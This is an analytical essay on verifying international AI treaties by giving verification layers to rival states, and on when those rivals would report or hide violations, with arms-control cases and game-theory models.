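# Splitting AI treaty verification among rivals, and what happens when the rivals share an interest in cheating

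## Splitting AI treaty verification among rival parties

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping their word. Research on how to do this for artificial intelligence (AI) is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025. One idea for making the checks trustworthy is to build several separate sets of them and give the sets to parties that distrust one another, so that no single party can hide a violation. This relies on the parties' distrust to bring violations to light, but rivals sometimes share a reason to keep quiet about them.

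### What a treaty would limit, and why states would want proof

The simplest thing a treaty could limit is the size of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a ceiling on training computation as one of their example goals because size is sometimes a proxy for risk. A treaty could also govern what happens after training. Baker and colleagues list, among other rules, requirements to test the most advanced models regularly for dangers to international security, to stop developing or widely releasing a model while its risks look unmanageable, and to restrict models specialised for military use. One such rule would require a state to measure how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction before anyone could deploy it at scale.

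These rules concern large-scale operations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Their methods would not necessarily catch anything smaller. Inspectors would track chips because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

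A state that holds back while its rival presses on may lose ground without becoming safer. If a carelessly secured AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain a terrible weapon, Baker and colleagues point out, a state that alone takes care still faces the hazard from its rival's systems and has also weakened its own industry. Scher and Thiergart add that some parties may see a strategic gain in cheating. They imagine the cheater as a government with ample money and expertise, and they suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other.

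The host is the state or company whose territory or premises contain the monitored data centre. The verifier, which does the checking, can be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces, or an outside body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The vendor is a supplier, meant to be neutral, that makes or operates the verification equipment or carries out audits. Hosts may accept an outside body more readily than a rival, which could use its access to steal secrets or sabotage machines. But an outside body has no intelligence service, and Baker and colleagues warn that it may take longer to set up.

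### The state of treaty-making in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with binding verification appears to exist. In 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed a legally binding Council of Europe convention on AI, meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* noted criticism that the convention lacks enforcement mechanisms. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security interests, which could cover much of what a treaty between great powers would need to inspect.

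Governments issued several declarations on AI in November 2026, but none provided for inspectors. Ten states, led by the United States, signed a text on securing AI supply chains that sets up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Governments including Japan and Norway joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in backing a French-led statement on sharing information and giving early warning of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes that statement as non-binding.

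The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) lists the contents of their joint declaration as United Nations reform, oil supplies, nuclear risks and immunity of state officials from prosecution, but not AI. *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*, published that day by the Italian outlet Key4biz, likewise reported that the leaders were willing to talk but had reached no global rules and no deal on chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement includes this agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the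 technology.

Washington and Beijing also agreed in September to a bilateral dialogue, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US developers have signed a White House accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes as voluntary self-regulation. So the verification schemes below are designs that nobody has run between hostile states, and Baker and colleagues say many technologies still need building or stress-testing.

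### Six layers and who would hold them

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. The verifier must establish that the declared work took place as described, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A party that wants to cheat will target whichever part is weakest. Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four parts and could therefore reveal a violation without help from the other layers.

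A layer-holder is the party that builds a layer, runs it or reads its output. Baker and colleagues study protocols and deliberately don't address which organisations should carry them out, so the holders in the table are inferred from who makes each device and who would want its readings.

| Layer | What it sees | Natural holder |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The code, data and models that the chip itself processes | The chip designer and its home state, or whoever controls the signing keys |
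| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or racks | A rival state, or a vendor |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | A rival state, or a vendor |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and decide to report | The office that receives the reports |
| Interviews of personnel | What staff let slip under questioning | Inspectors from a rival state or an outside body |
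| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and penetrated computer systems | Rival states with strong services |

The on-chip layer depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record every job and sign a certificate that identifies the code and data used to produce each model. The chip vendor usually decides which software is approved. A treaty could transfer that power to the verifier by revoking the vendor's cryptographic keys, so whoever controls the keys controls this layer. This layer gives the clearest view of a chip's work, but its security is poor so far. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the relevant technologies.

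Taps and sensors monitor the chips from outside. Even a tap at the level of whole servers would receive about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data or analyse it as it arrives. Sensors provide cruder information. The verifier uses power draw and similar signals to estimate how much computing took place, then checks whether the declared jobs add up to roughly that total. These estimates have a margin of error, so a small undeclared job can go undetected. To test the declarations, the verifier re-runs random pieces of the declared jobs on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides secure, with the verifier supplying and guarding the machines and the host controlling what information leaves.

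The other three layers make use of the fact that large projects need many people. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google's credits for Gemini list 1,254. A whistleblower programme gives such people a safe and narrow channel to the verifier, perhaps with a reward, while interviews may draw information from people who never meant to disclose it. Intelligence work, unlike both, can succeed without the host's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts.

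Physical inspection fits awkwardly into this scheme. Baker and colleagues treat cameras in data centres and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplements, because neither can complete any of the four parts alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of work by its staff members Scher and Thiergart puts both first, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with existing technology. Most of the more sophisticated devices need years of development.

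### Technical independence and independence of interest

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", with substantial redundancy. They mean that each layer has its own assumptions and weak points, and that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. This is technical independence, which means that one fault does not disable two layers.

The qualifier "largely" is needed because, by the paper's own analysis, the verification layers share several weaknesses. Taps and sensors both depend on trusted chips to analyse what they collect. Encryption between chips, which some on-chip security features use, can prevent a tap from reading the data unless the host hands over the keys. If AI systems take over most engineering work, fewer people will know about a violation. That would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and leave intelligence services with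 fewer human sources. However, tampering with chips also takes people, who can reveal it, so the personnel layers help protect the technical ones.

Two parties that hold verification data have independent interests if no single motive would keep both silent. This is separate from whether their instruments can fail together. A power sensor and a chip log may have no component in common, but if the same ministry reads both, one order is enough to suppress both readings. Conversely, two bitter rivals might each read taps from the same factory, and a single design flaw would then make both taps fail, however eager each rival was to denounce the other.

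The RAND paper says much less about this second property. It suggests that a state with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to verify and enforce China's compliance because doing so would serve US interests, "and vice versa". That is a reasonable assumption about many violations, but the paper does not test it. The collusion discussed in its main text is on the host's side, among chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users working under government direction against a separate verifier. Its guardrails against the verifier deal with espionage, sabotage and abuse of enforcement powers. The main text does not examine a verifier that detects a violation and prefers to say nothing, or two verifiers that share that preference. This is a gap in scope more than an error, since the paper sets aside the choice of verifying organisations, but a treaty's designers would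 have to address it.

Adversarial separation means giving different layers of verification to parties that distrust one another, with the aim of making their interests independent. For example, a treaty between rival states A and B might cap training runs at a data centre in A. Without this separation, A might operate both the chip logs and the power sensors, each of which would miss a forbidden run one time in ten. If their faults are unrelated, both would miss it one time in a hundred. That figure gives B no assurance, because the state that ordered the run also reads both instruments.

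If the layers are split, A's chip company keeps the signing keys, and B builds and reads the network taps. A can doctor its logs, but they will no longer match the traffic B has sampled. A can also use its signed records to contest an accusation that B invents. To hide the run, A must either defeat the taps or get B to stay silent. B would normally speak up, because it falls behind with every run A completes in secret.

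B may keep quiet about an oversized run by A even when its taps detect it. B may have an oversized run of its own that A's spies have found, in which case each could leave the other alone without communicating (tacit tolerance). Or A may have offered B a share in the finished model in return for its silence (collusion). If B would keep quiet in three cases out of ten and its taps miss one run in ten, the chance that the run stays hidden is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent. Giving B a second, technically independent instrument of the same quality lowers this to 30.7 per cent, but adding more would not lower it below 30. Only another holder of a layer that can reveal the run, with reasons for silence that differ from B's, could do that. A third party, meaning a state that the run affects but that holds no such layer, has no means of finding out for itself.

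No settled literature addresses this problem as a whole. The relevant evidence comes from AI verification research, the history of arms control and of whaling, the economics of auditing, and cryptography, and applying it to AI treaties requires inference at several points. This evidence bears on the claim that adversarial separation protects only against cheating that meets the reporting condition, which is that at least one layer-holder can see the violation and gains more from exposing it than from staying silent. If every holder who can see a violation would rather keep quiet, giving those same holders more layers will not expose it, so a treaty's protection depends on who holds the layers as well as on how well the layers work.

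## When a party that sees a violation will report it

A layer-holder that detects a violation still has to decide whether to expose it. It gains from doing so when

*H* + *R* > *T* + *C*

*H* is the harm the holder would prevent by speaking, and *R* is any reward for doing so, such as a payment or credit with allies. *T* is the value of the holder's own violations, which others now tolerate and which it would lose if the accused state accused it in return. *C* is whatever else the holder could lose by speaking, through retaliation, exposure of the spies or instruments behind the evidence, or the collapse of the treaty. The holder has to estimate all four before it speaks. Weak evidence lowers *H*, because an accusation prevents less harm when others are less likely to believe it.

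*H* can be much smaller than the harm the violation does. If state A would finish a forbidden training run whatever anyone said, and no government would respond, state B averts little harm by announcing the violation. But the announcement might also free B from its treaty obligations, and *H* should include that benefit.

Suppose B has detected A's run. In arbitrary units, exposing it would spare B a harm of 10 and bring a reward of 1, a total gain of 11. But B also has a hidden run worth 6, which A has found and would reveal in response, and B would lose another 4 through retaliation and lost sources. B reports the violation because the gain of 11 exceeds the loss of 10. If the hidden run were worth 8, the loss would be 12 and B would keep quiet, even though its instruments and A's violation would be the same.

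### How joint silence changes the miss rate

The usual argument for using several layers of verification is that any one instrument can miss a violation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine ten methods, from satellite imagery to customs records, and suggest that the strengths of one could cover the weaknesses of another. Combining methods doesn't help if the parties operating them all prefer to stay silent, because a violation would go unreported even if every method detected it.

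If three layers each detect 90 per cent of violations and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that all three holders prefer silence, the violation can stay hidden either because they don't report it or, in the other 90 per cent of cases, because all three instruments miss it. The chance that nobody exposes it is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10.1 per cent, which is about a hundred times the original figure.

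If the same holders get three more layers of the same quality, the chance that every instrument fails falls to one in a million. The total barely changes, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001 is still about 10 per cent.

An outsider with much worse equipment would help far more than extra layers. Suppose it detects only half of all violations but reports everything it finds, because it has none of the holders' reasons for silence. It would expose half of the violations the holders conceal and half of those they fail to detect, so the miss rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.1009, or about 5 per cent. Extra layers shrink only the 0.9 × 0.001 part of the sum, which was already tiny, and leave the 10 per cent that comes from joint silence unchanged.

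Verification suffers most when holders stay silent together. If each holder had its own unrelated 10 per cent chance of preferring silence, each would expose 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of violations. The chance that all three would fail to expose a violation would then be 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.7 per cent. Adversarial separation is meant to cut that chance from 10.1 per cent to around 0.7 per cent by choosing holders whose motives for silence differ.

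These inputs are illustrative, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel layers is. But the comparison does not depend much on the assumed 10 per cent chance of joint silence. With the same instruments, the outsider does better than three extra layers whenever that chance exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Below that level, better equipment helps more than the outsider does.

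The comparison is more sensitive to whether the outsider's motives are separate from the holders'. If the outsider would also prefer silence in half the cases where the holders do, the miss rate is about 7.5 per cent instead of 5. The outsider also needs its own detector, so a third party would have to become a layer-holder before it could fill this role.

### Four kinds of violation

The chance that all the holders stay silent varies too much between violations to be given as a single figure. They have much more reason to conceal some violations than others, depending on who breaks the rule and who is harmed.

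| Violation | AI example | What decides the holders' choice | Does separation catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, harmful to another holder | A trains a model above the agreed ceiling and gains a military lead over B | *H* is large for B | Usually, if B can see it |
| One-sided, harmless to the other holders | A skips a required safety test on a model that it supplies only to a small, distant state | *H* is close to zero | Only if speaking is cheap or brings a reward |
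| Committed by all holders | A and B each run an undeclared data centre | *T* is large for both | Rarely |
| Committed by all holders at a third party's expense | A and B both use military models that the treaty forbids against state D | *T* is large and *H* is close to zero | Almost never |

Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is trying to hide unauthorised data centres or training from the rest, which covers the two one-sided kinds of violation. Even when a violation harms another holder, that holder can report it only if it can detect it. If state A's training run threatens state B but only state C's taps can reveal it, B's strong interest in exposing the run won't help unless C shares that interest or B can reward C for reporting it.

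When a one-sided violation harms none of the other holders, the condition reduces to *R* > *T* + *C*. A rival might still report the violation just to embarrass A. It might also keep the evidence and trade it later for a concession, in which case a rival that began with no stake in the violation would be colluding in it.

If all the holders are cheating, they may tacitly tolerate each other's violations and stay quiet, and repeated dealings can sustain this. The tolerance is less stable when the violations are unequal, because a holder with a small undeclared data centre may gladly give it up to stop a rival's much larger one. If the violations harm D but not A or B, neither A nor B has this reason to report the other. D has a strong reason to report them but holds no layer of the verification.

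Whether a party sees a violation as a threat to itself depends on what it believes about the danger the treaty addresses. A treaty might cap training runs out of fear that humans could lose control of a very capable system. A government that shares this fear will see a rival's oversized run as a threat to itself. One that dismisses the fear will consider only its own commercial or military losses, and may treat the same run as harmless if those are small.

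### How cryptographers state the assumption

Cryptographers face a similar problem when they divide a secret among people who might conspire, and they state how many conspirators a scheme can withstand. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret into *n* pieces so that any *t* of them are enough to recover it, but *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

For *t* = 2 the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 5, the person sharing it might choose the line 5 + 3*x* and give three participants its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two participants can work out the slope and follow the line back to 5, but one participant alone cannot, because a line through a single point could lead back to any secret. Larger values of *t* need curves. Shamir also has the numbers wrap around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock, so that a single piece leaves every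 possible secret equally likely.

Shamir's example is a company that requires three executives' cards to sign a cheque, so that a dishonest executive needs "at least two accomplices". He thought such schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that would also fit the parties in adversarial separation. But he did not claim that suspicion prevents conspiracy. Any *t* participants can defeat the scheme by pooling their pieces, and whoever sets it up has to take this into account when choosing *t*.

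To conceal a violation, every holder of a verification layer who can see it must stay silent. There may be far fewer of these holders than there are layers in the treaty. If a forbidden run is too small to show up in power readings and too secret for most staff to know about, perhaps only the chip logs and network taps can reveal it. The silence of two holders would then be enough to conceal the run, even under a treaty with six layers.

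Procedural rules can lower the number further. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. If a treaty applied the same rule to publishing a finding, one holder could suppress what another had detected. Shamir likewise notes that requiring everyone's consent protects against misuse but lets any member paralyse the group with a veto, so he suggests choosing *t* and *n* so that a large majority can act and a large minority can block.

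Shamir's guarantee depends on the number of conspirators, whatever their motives. Later cryptographers commonly sorted participants into good ones, who follow the instructions, and bad ones, who may not. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) instead assumed that all participants follow the instructions only when it serves them. Each participant's first priority is to learn the secret, and the second is for as few others as possible to learn it.

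Under these preferences, nobody in Shamir's scheme announces their piece. Suppose recovering the secret takes three pieces and everyone must announce simultaneously. A participant's announcement cannot affect what she receives from the others. If exactly two others announce, she can recover the secret with her own piece, and by withholding that piece she keeps the secret from those two. Announcing never helps her and sometimes leaves her worse off, so she stays silent, and everyone else reasons the same way.

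Halpern and Teague proved that adding more rounds does not solve this if everyone knows the maximum number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, which removes the reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. They solved the problem by letting chance determine when the procedure ends, so that it has no fixed last round. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) describes the three-person version, in which the participants repeat a four-round exchange and can learn the secret only in a repetition where three binary values all equal one. A participant who withholds a piece too early risks ending the exchange before anyone has learned the secret.

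Treaty holders' preferences differ from those in Halpern and Teague's model, because a state that has detected a violation already knows the secret. But their result still shows that distributing information does not give anyone a reason to disclose it. A treaty could require holders to submit sealed readings on a fixed schedule, before analysing them, so that they could not pick out and withhold the incriminating ones. Halpern and Teague did not propose this, but their solution suggests it. A holder could defeat the requirement by secretly analysing its readings first.

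Halpern and Teague tested whether any one participant could gain by deviating, but a coalition can gain even when no individual can. The slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. No player gains by switching to 1 alone, but two who switch together double their payoff. If 0 stands for honest reporting and 1 for covering up for a partner, a treaty that looks stable when each government is considered separately may be unstable when two act together.

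*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) calls an arrangement *k*-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to *k* participants can do better when the coalition deviates. This rules out even deviations that benefit only one member, because that member might threaten or pay the others to go along. The paper's secret-sharing procedures meet this standard only when the coalition is smaller than the number of pieces needed to recover the secret. If recovery requires all *n* pieces, they resist coalitions of at most *n* − 1.

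Adversarial separation has a similar limit. If every holder can see a violation, any group that leaves out one honest holder will fail to conceal it, but all the holders together will succeed. Abraham and colleagues think it reasonable to limit the size of coalitions because large ones are difficult to form and coordinate. That is less reassuring for an AI treaty whose layers belong to two or three governments already in regular contact, because even a coalition of all of them would be small.

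The same paper allows for people whose motives the designer has misjudged. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a selfish user had no reason to share files, and almost 70 per cent of users shared none, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. In secret sharing such people are a hazard, because they might give their pieces to a coalition. In a treaty they could be useful, because one holder with an unforeseen reason to report a violation would end the group's silence about it. A new government that wants to discredit its predecessor might be such a holder, though designers could hardly rely on that.

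### Two violations that a rival exposed

The United States twice accused Moscow of breaking an arms treaty in ways that threatened American interests. Both violations were one-sided and harmed a party able to see them, so splitting verification among rivals should have worked. The United States did make the accusations, but one took about six months and the other about six years.

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

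The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983, an American spy satellite detected a radar ten storeys high near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. American analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years, so the delay came from slow detection rather than unwillingness to report the radar.

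Washington "immediately branded" the Soviet radar a violation, the Los Angeles Times later reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It made the charge formally on 23 January 1984, about six months after the detection, when Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance. Congress had asked for the report in legislation, according to his covering message (Reagan Library, 1984). Such a request makes it harder for a government to stay silent, because it would have to withhold or falsify an answer.

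Domestic politics affected how much the public learned. A presidential advisory panel had sent Reagan its own findings in December 1983, and its most serious allegation concerned the radar. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the White House released a summary only after a long delay and under pressure from conservative senators.

Moscow told the Americans that the radar station was for tracking objects in space, but Soviet officials knew this was untrue. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Another Soviet paper in the same collection, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, answered the American charge by pointing to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

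The two sides also bargained in private. The U.S. State Department memorandum *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* listed ways for Moscow to back down, including dismantling the radar and perhaps building a space facility on the site. In July 1988, Soviet officials offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, but they still denied any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

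The Soviet Union admitted the violation on 23 October 1989, more than six years after the satellite found the radar. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. By then the United States had made dismantling the radar a condition for concluding a treaty on strategic weapons, so the Soviet Union had something to gain by conceding.

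The inequality fits this case well. American analysts expected the radar to begin operating in 1987 and believed it could then manage a nationwide missile defence, so *H* was large. *C* was probably modest, since both superpowers already relied on satellites to check each other's compliance and a picture of a huge building revealed little about how Washington had found it. *T* was not zero, because Moscow was making accusations about American radars in Greenland and England, but fear of such counter-accusations had not kept Washington quiet. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted Shevardnadze as claiming that admitting the Soviet violation gave Moscow "the legal and moral right" to demand answers about the American radars.

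#### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections under it ended in May 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). After that, each side had to depend mainly on its own intelligence.

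Russia exploited an exception in the INF Treaty that let the parties test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests looked permissible by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. An AI developer could try something similar by splitting a forbidden training run into jobs that each stay under the ceiling.

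The tests began in 2008. By the end of 2011, according to Arms Control Today, the Obama administration had concluded that they were a compliance concern and had mentioned the matter to Congress. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, first raised it with Russia in May 2013. In January 2014, the United States briefed its NATO allies and the story reached the press. The State Department said it was still reviewing whether a violation had occurred, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States formally and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, more than two and a half years after the administration had told Congress of its concern.

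| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First activity that the United States detected | July 1983 | Tests from 2008 |
| Formal public charge | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| Delay between them | About six months | About six years |
| Response of the accused state | Denial, then admission in October 1989 | Continued denial through the treaty's end in August 2019 |

Ambiguous evidence explains part of the longer delay. Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that American officials knew about the cruise missile tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Its range was also hard to estimate, because the treaty counted the distance a cruise missile could fly until its fuel ran out, and a single test may fall well short of that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that intelligence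 analysts had disagreed for a long time, or that a flight in perhaps 2012 or 2013 was the first to exceed the limit.

Some members of Congress suspected a political motive. In February 2014, two senators asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress to protect ratification of New START, a treaty limiting longer-range nuclear weapons. That could explain silence before the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, but not during the three and a half years that followed. A broader wish to preserve arms control with Russia could explain some of the later delay. The public evidence does not show how much each motive contributed, but technical doubt more easily explains the delay before 2011 than the further wait until May 2013 to confront Moscow.

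Accusing Russia risked exposing how the United States had detected the violation. Coats said that Russia responded by denying everything, making counter-accusations and demanding more information to learn the method of detection. Washington gave Moscow some details privately but did not publish the missile's Russian designation until late 2017. Russia acknowledged the missile's existence only after that, and still denied that it could fly a forbidden distance. Withholding details protected American sources, which lowered *C*, but made the public accusation easier to deny, which lowered *H*. An AI verifier that relied on a spy or a concealed sensor would face the same difficulty.

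The accusation also failed to stop the violation. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Coats believed that Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while building a forbidden force itself. The accusation still gave the United States a public reason to leave, which ended its one-sided restraint but also ended the treaty.

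Both delays would be more serious under an AI treaty. The satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar about four years before its expected completion, so a charge six months later still left time to respond. A forbidden training run that took a few months could finish before even a government as quick as Reagan's made its charge, and a delay as long as the one over the 9M729 would be far too long. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, but the time a government spends deciding whether to report a violation shortens that warning.

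Two accusations also cannot show how often rivals report the violations they detect. Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 are well known because the United States exposed them. A violation that a state detects but does not report may become public only if someone confesses or an archive opens, so the known cases probably make rivals look more willing to report than they are.

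## Tacit mutual tolerance of violations

Tacit tolerance can last for years if each government expects that any accusation it makes will bring one in return.

Game theorists study such arrangements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose states A and B each run a forbidden data centre and each has detected the other's. Every year B gains *g* from its own cheating and loses *h* from A's. If B exposes A, it gains a one-off *b*, perhaps in prestige or support from allies. A then exposes B, and both comply from then on, for a payoff of zero.

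B also cares less about later years than about this one. It multiplies next year's gains and losses by *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, those of the year after by *δ*², and so on. A yearly income of *g* − *h* that lasts for ever is then worth (*g* − *h*)/(1 − *δ*) today, and B stays silent if

(*g* − *h*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b*

With *g* = 5, *h* = 3 and *b* = 12, B earns 2 a year from the arrangement. At *δ* = 0.9 that income is worth 20, which is more than *b*, so B keeps quiet. At *δ* = 0.8 it is worth only 10, so B speaks up. B keeps quiet only when *δ* is above about 0.83.

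This is the earlier reporting inequality applied over repeated periods. *T*, the value of B's own tolerated violations, is *g*/(1 − *δ*), and *H*, the harm that B would prevent by reporting, is *h*/(1 − *δ*). The one-off gain *b* is the reward *R* minus the other costs *C*. At *δ* = 0.9, *T* is 50 and *H* + *b* is 30 + 12 = 42, so B does better by saying nothing.

*δ* reflects both B's patience and the chance that the arrangement will last. If B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that it will break down for some unrelated reason, *δ* can be no higher than 0.9. A government that expects the competition over AI to be settled within a few years should use a much lower figure, which makes silence harder to sustain. A known end date also makes silence harder to sustain. In the last year silence is worth 2 and exposure 12, so B would speak, and A, expecting this, would have reason to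 speak first. Halpern and Teague found the same unravelling in secret sharing.

The condition must also hold for both states. If A gains 3 a year from its own data centre and loses 5 a year from B's, A loses 2 a year by keeping quiet and will end the arrangement even if B is content with it.

### Would real rivals tolerate real harm?

Once *h* reaches *g*, a state gains nothing by staying silent, and any positive *b* is enough to make it report. This is the main objection to expecting tacit tolerance under an AI treaty. States would negotiate such a treaty because they feared each other's systems. If A's forbidden training runs threaten B, then *h* is large and B should report them, even if it has to give up its own. A shared fear of losing control of a very capable system would also lower *g*, because B's own runs would endanger B.

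One reply is that a state is not a single actor. The formula applies to whoever decides whether to report, and that office's gains and losses may be quite different from the country's. Suppose country B gains 5 a year from its own cheating and loses 6 from A's. Its military, which reads the network taps, wants the forbidden systems for itself, so it gains 4 and bears only 1 of the loss. At *δ* = 0.9, the country should expose A at once, but the military gains 30 from silence and only 12 from exposure. An AI company that advises its government on the taps' recordings might make a similar calculation. A rival's violation can even help such organizations by strengthening their case for funding.

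Exposure may also force the exposer to stop its own violations. For the state as a whole, this doesn't answer the objection, because the formula already counts the loss of *g*. But B might also lose something else, such as secrets that inspectors come across while checking A's counter-accusation, and that could turn *b* into a loss. With *g* = 5, *h* = 6 and *δ* = 0.9, silence leaves B worse off by 10 in total, so B will stay silent only if exposure would cause it a loss at least that large. Governments can also misjudge the figures. If A and B each expect to win an unregulated race, each will overestimate *g* and underestimate *h*, and both may keep quiet about violations that leave both worse off.

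These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A head of government who learns of a rival's run and considers it a grave threat has strong reason to overrule the military. Tolerance is more likely when the harm is moderate or slow, or when the people who suffer it have no say in the decision.

### Hiding a violation to protect the rules

The objection also assumes that exposing a violation would stop it. If it would not, B's choice no longer depends on *h*, but on how other states react. Suppose the news leads them to start cheating from the following year, which harms B by a further *k* a year. At *δ* = 0.9 the future harm comes to 9*k*, so B should stay silent if *k* is more than about 1.3, even though *b* is still 12. This applies even if B is not cheating.

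Carnegie and Carson (2018) develop this reasoning in detail in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicizing violations can weaken rules in two ways, even if it also strengthens them by shaming violators and reassuring everyone else, as many scholars of international relations assume. Under the pessimism mechanism, news of a violation raises the known rate of noncompliance, so other states conclude that breaking the rule carries less stigma than they had thought. Under the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy has gained a dangerous capability and breaks the rule in self-defence.

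The model has three states, here called the violator, the enforcer and the onlooker. The violator's potential gain from breaking the rule is randomly set to large or small. If the violator breaks the rule, the enforcer sees this but the onlooker does not. The punishment the enforcer can inflict is also random, either heavy or light. The enforcer then publishes its evidence or hides it, and the act of hiding slightly reduces its payoff. If the enforcer publishes, the violator can return to compliance and escape punishment, or continue and accept it. Finally, the onlooker decides whether to break the rule too.

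The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply. It therefore publicizes a violation if doing so would make the violator back down, since the onlooker would then have no reason to cheat. It also publicizes the violation if the onlooker would comply either way. It hides the violation only when the violator will not back down and the onlooker would cheat if it knew of the violation but not if it only suspected one.

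So the onlooker has to trust the silence to some extent. Suppose that complying leaves it 2 units better off than cheating if the other state complies, and 3 units worse off if the other state cheats. If it hears nothing, it will comply as long as it thinks the other state is more than 60 per cent likely to comply. At 70 per cent, it expects to gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or 0.5, from complying. If the onlooker already knew the violator's motives, it could work out what the violator had done, and hiding it would be pointless. In the complete-information version of the model, the enforcer always publishes.

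In their appendix, Carnegie and Carson compare this strategic enforcer with a monitor that must report every violation it finds, as an international agency might. The onlooker complies when that monitor reports nothing, because it can be sure that no violation occurred. Silence from a strategic enforcer could mean either compliance or concealment, and the game can settle in one of two ways. In one, the onlooker trusts the silence and complies, which lets the enforcer hide the violations it cannot reverse. In the other, the onlooker cheats whenever it hears nothing, so the enforcer gains nothing by hiding violations and publishes whatever it finds.

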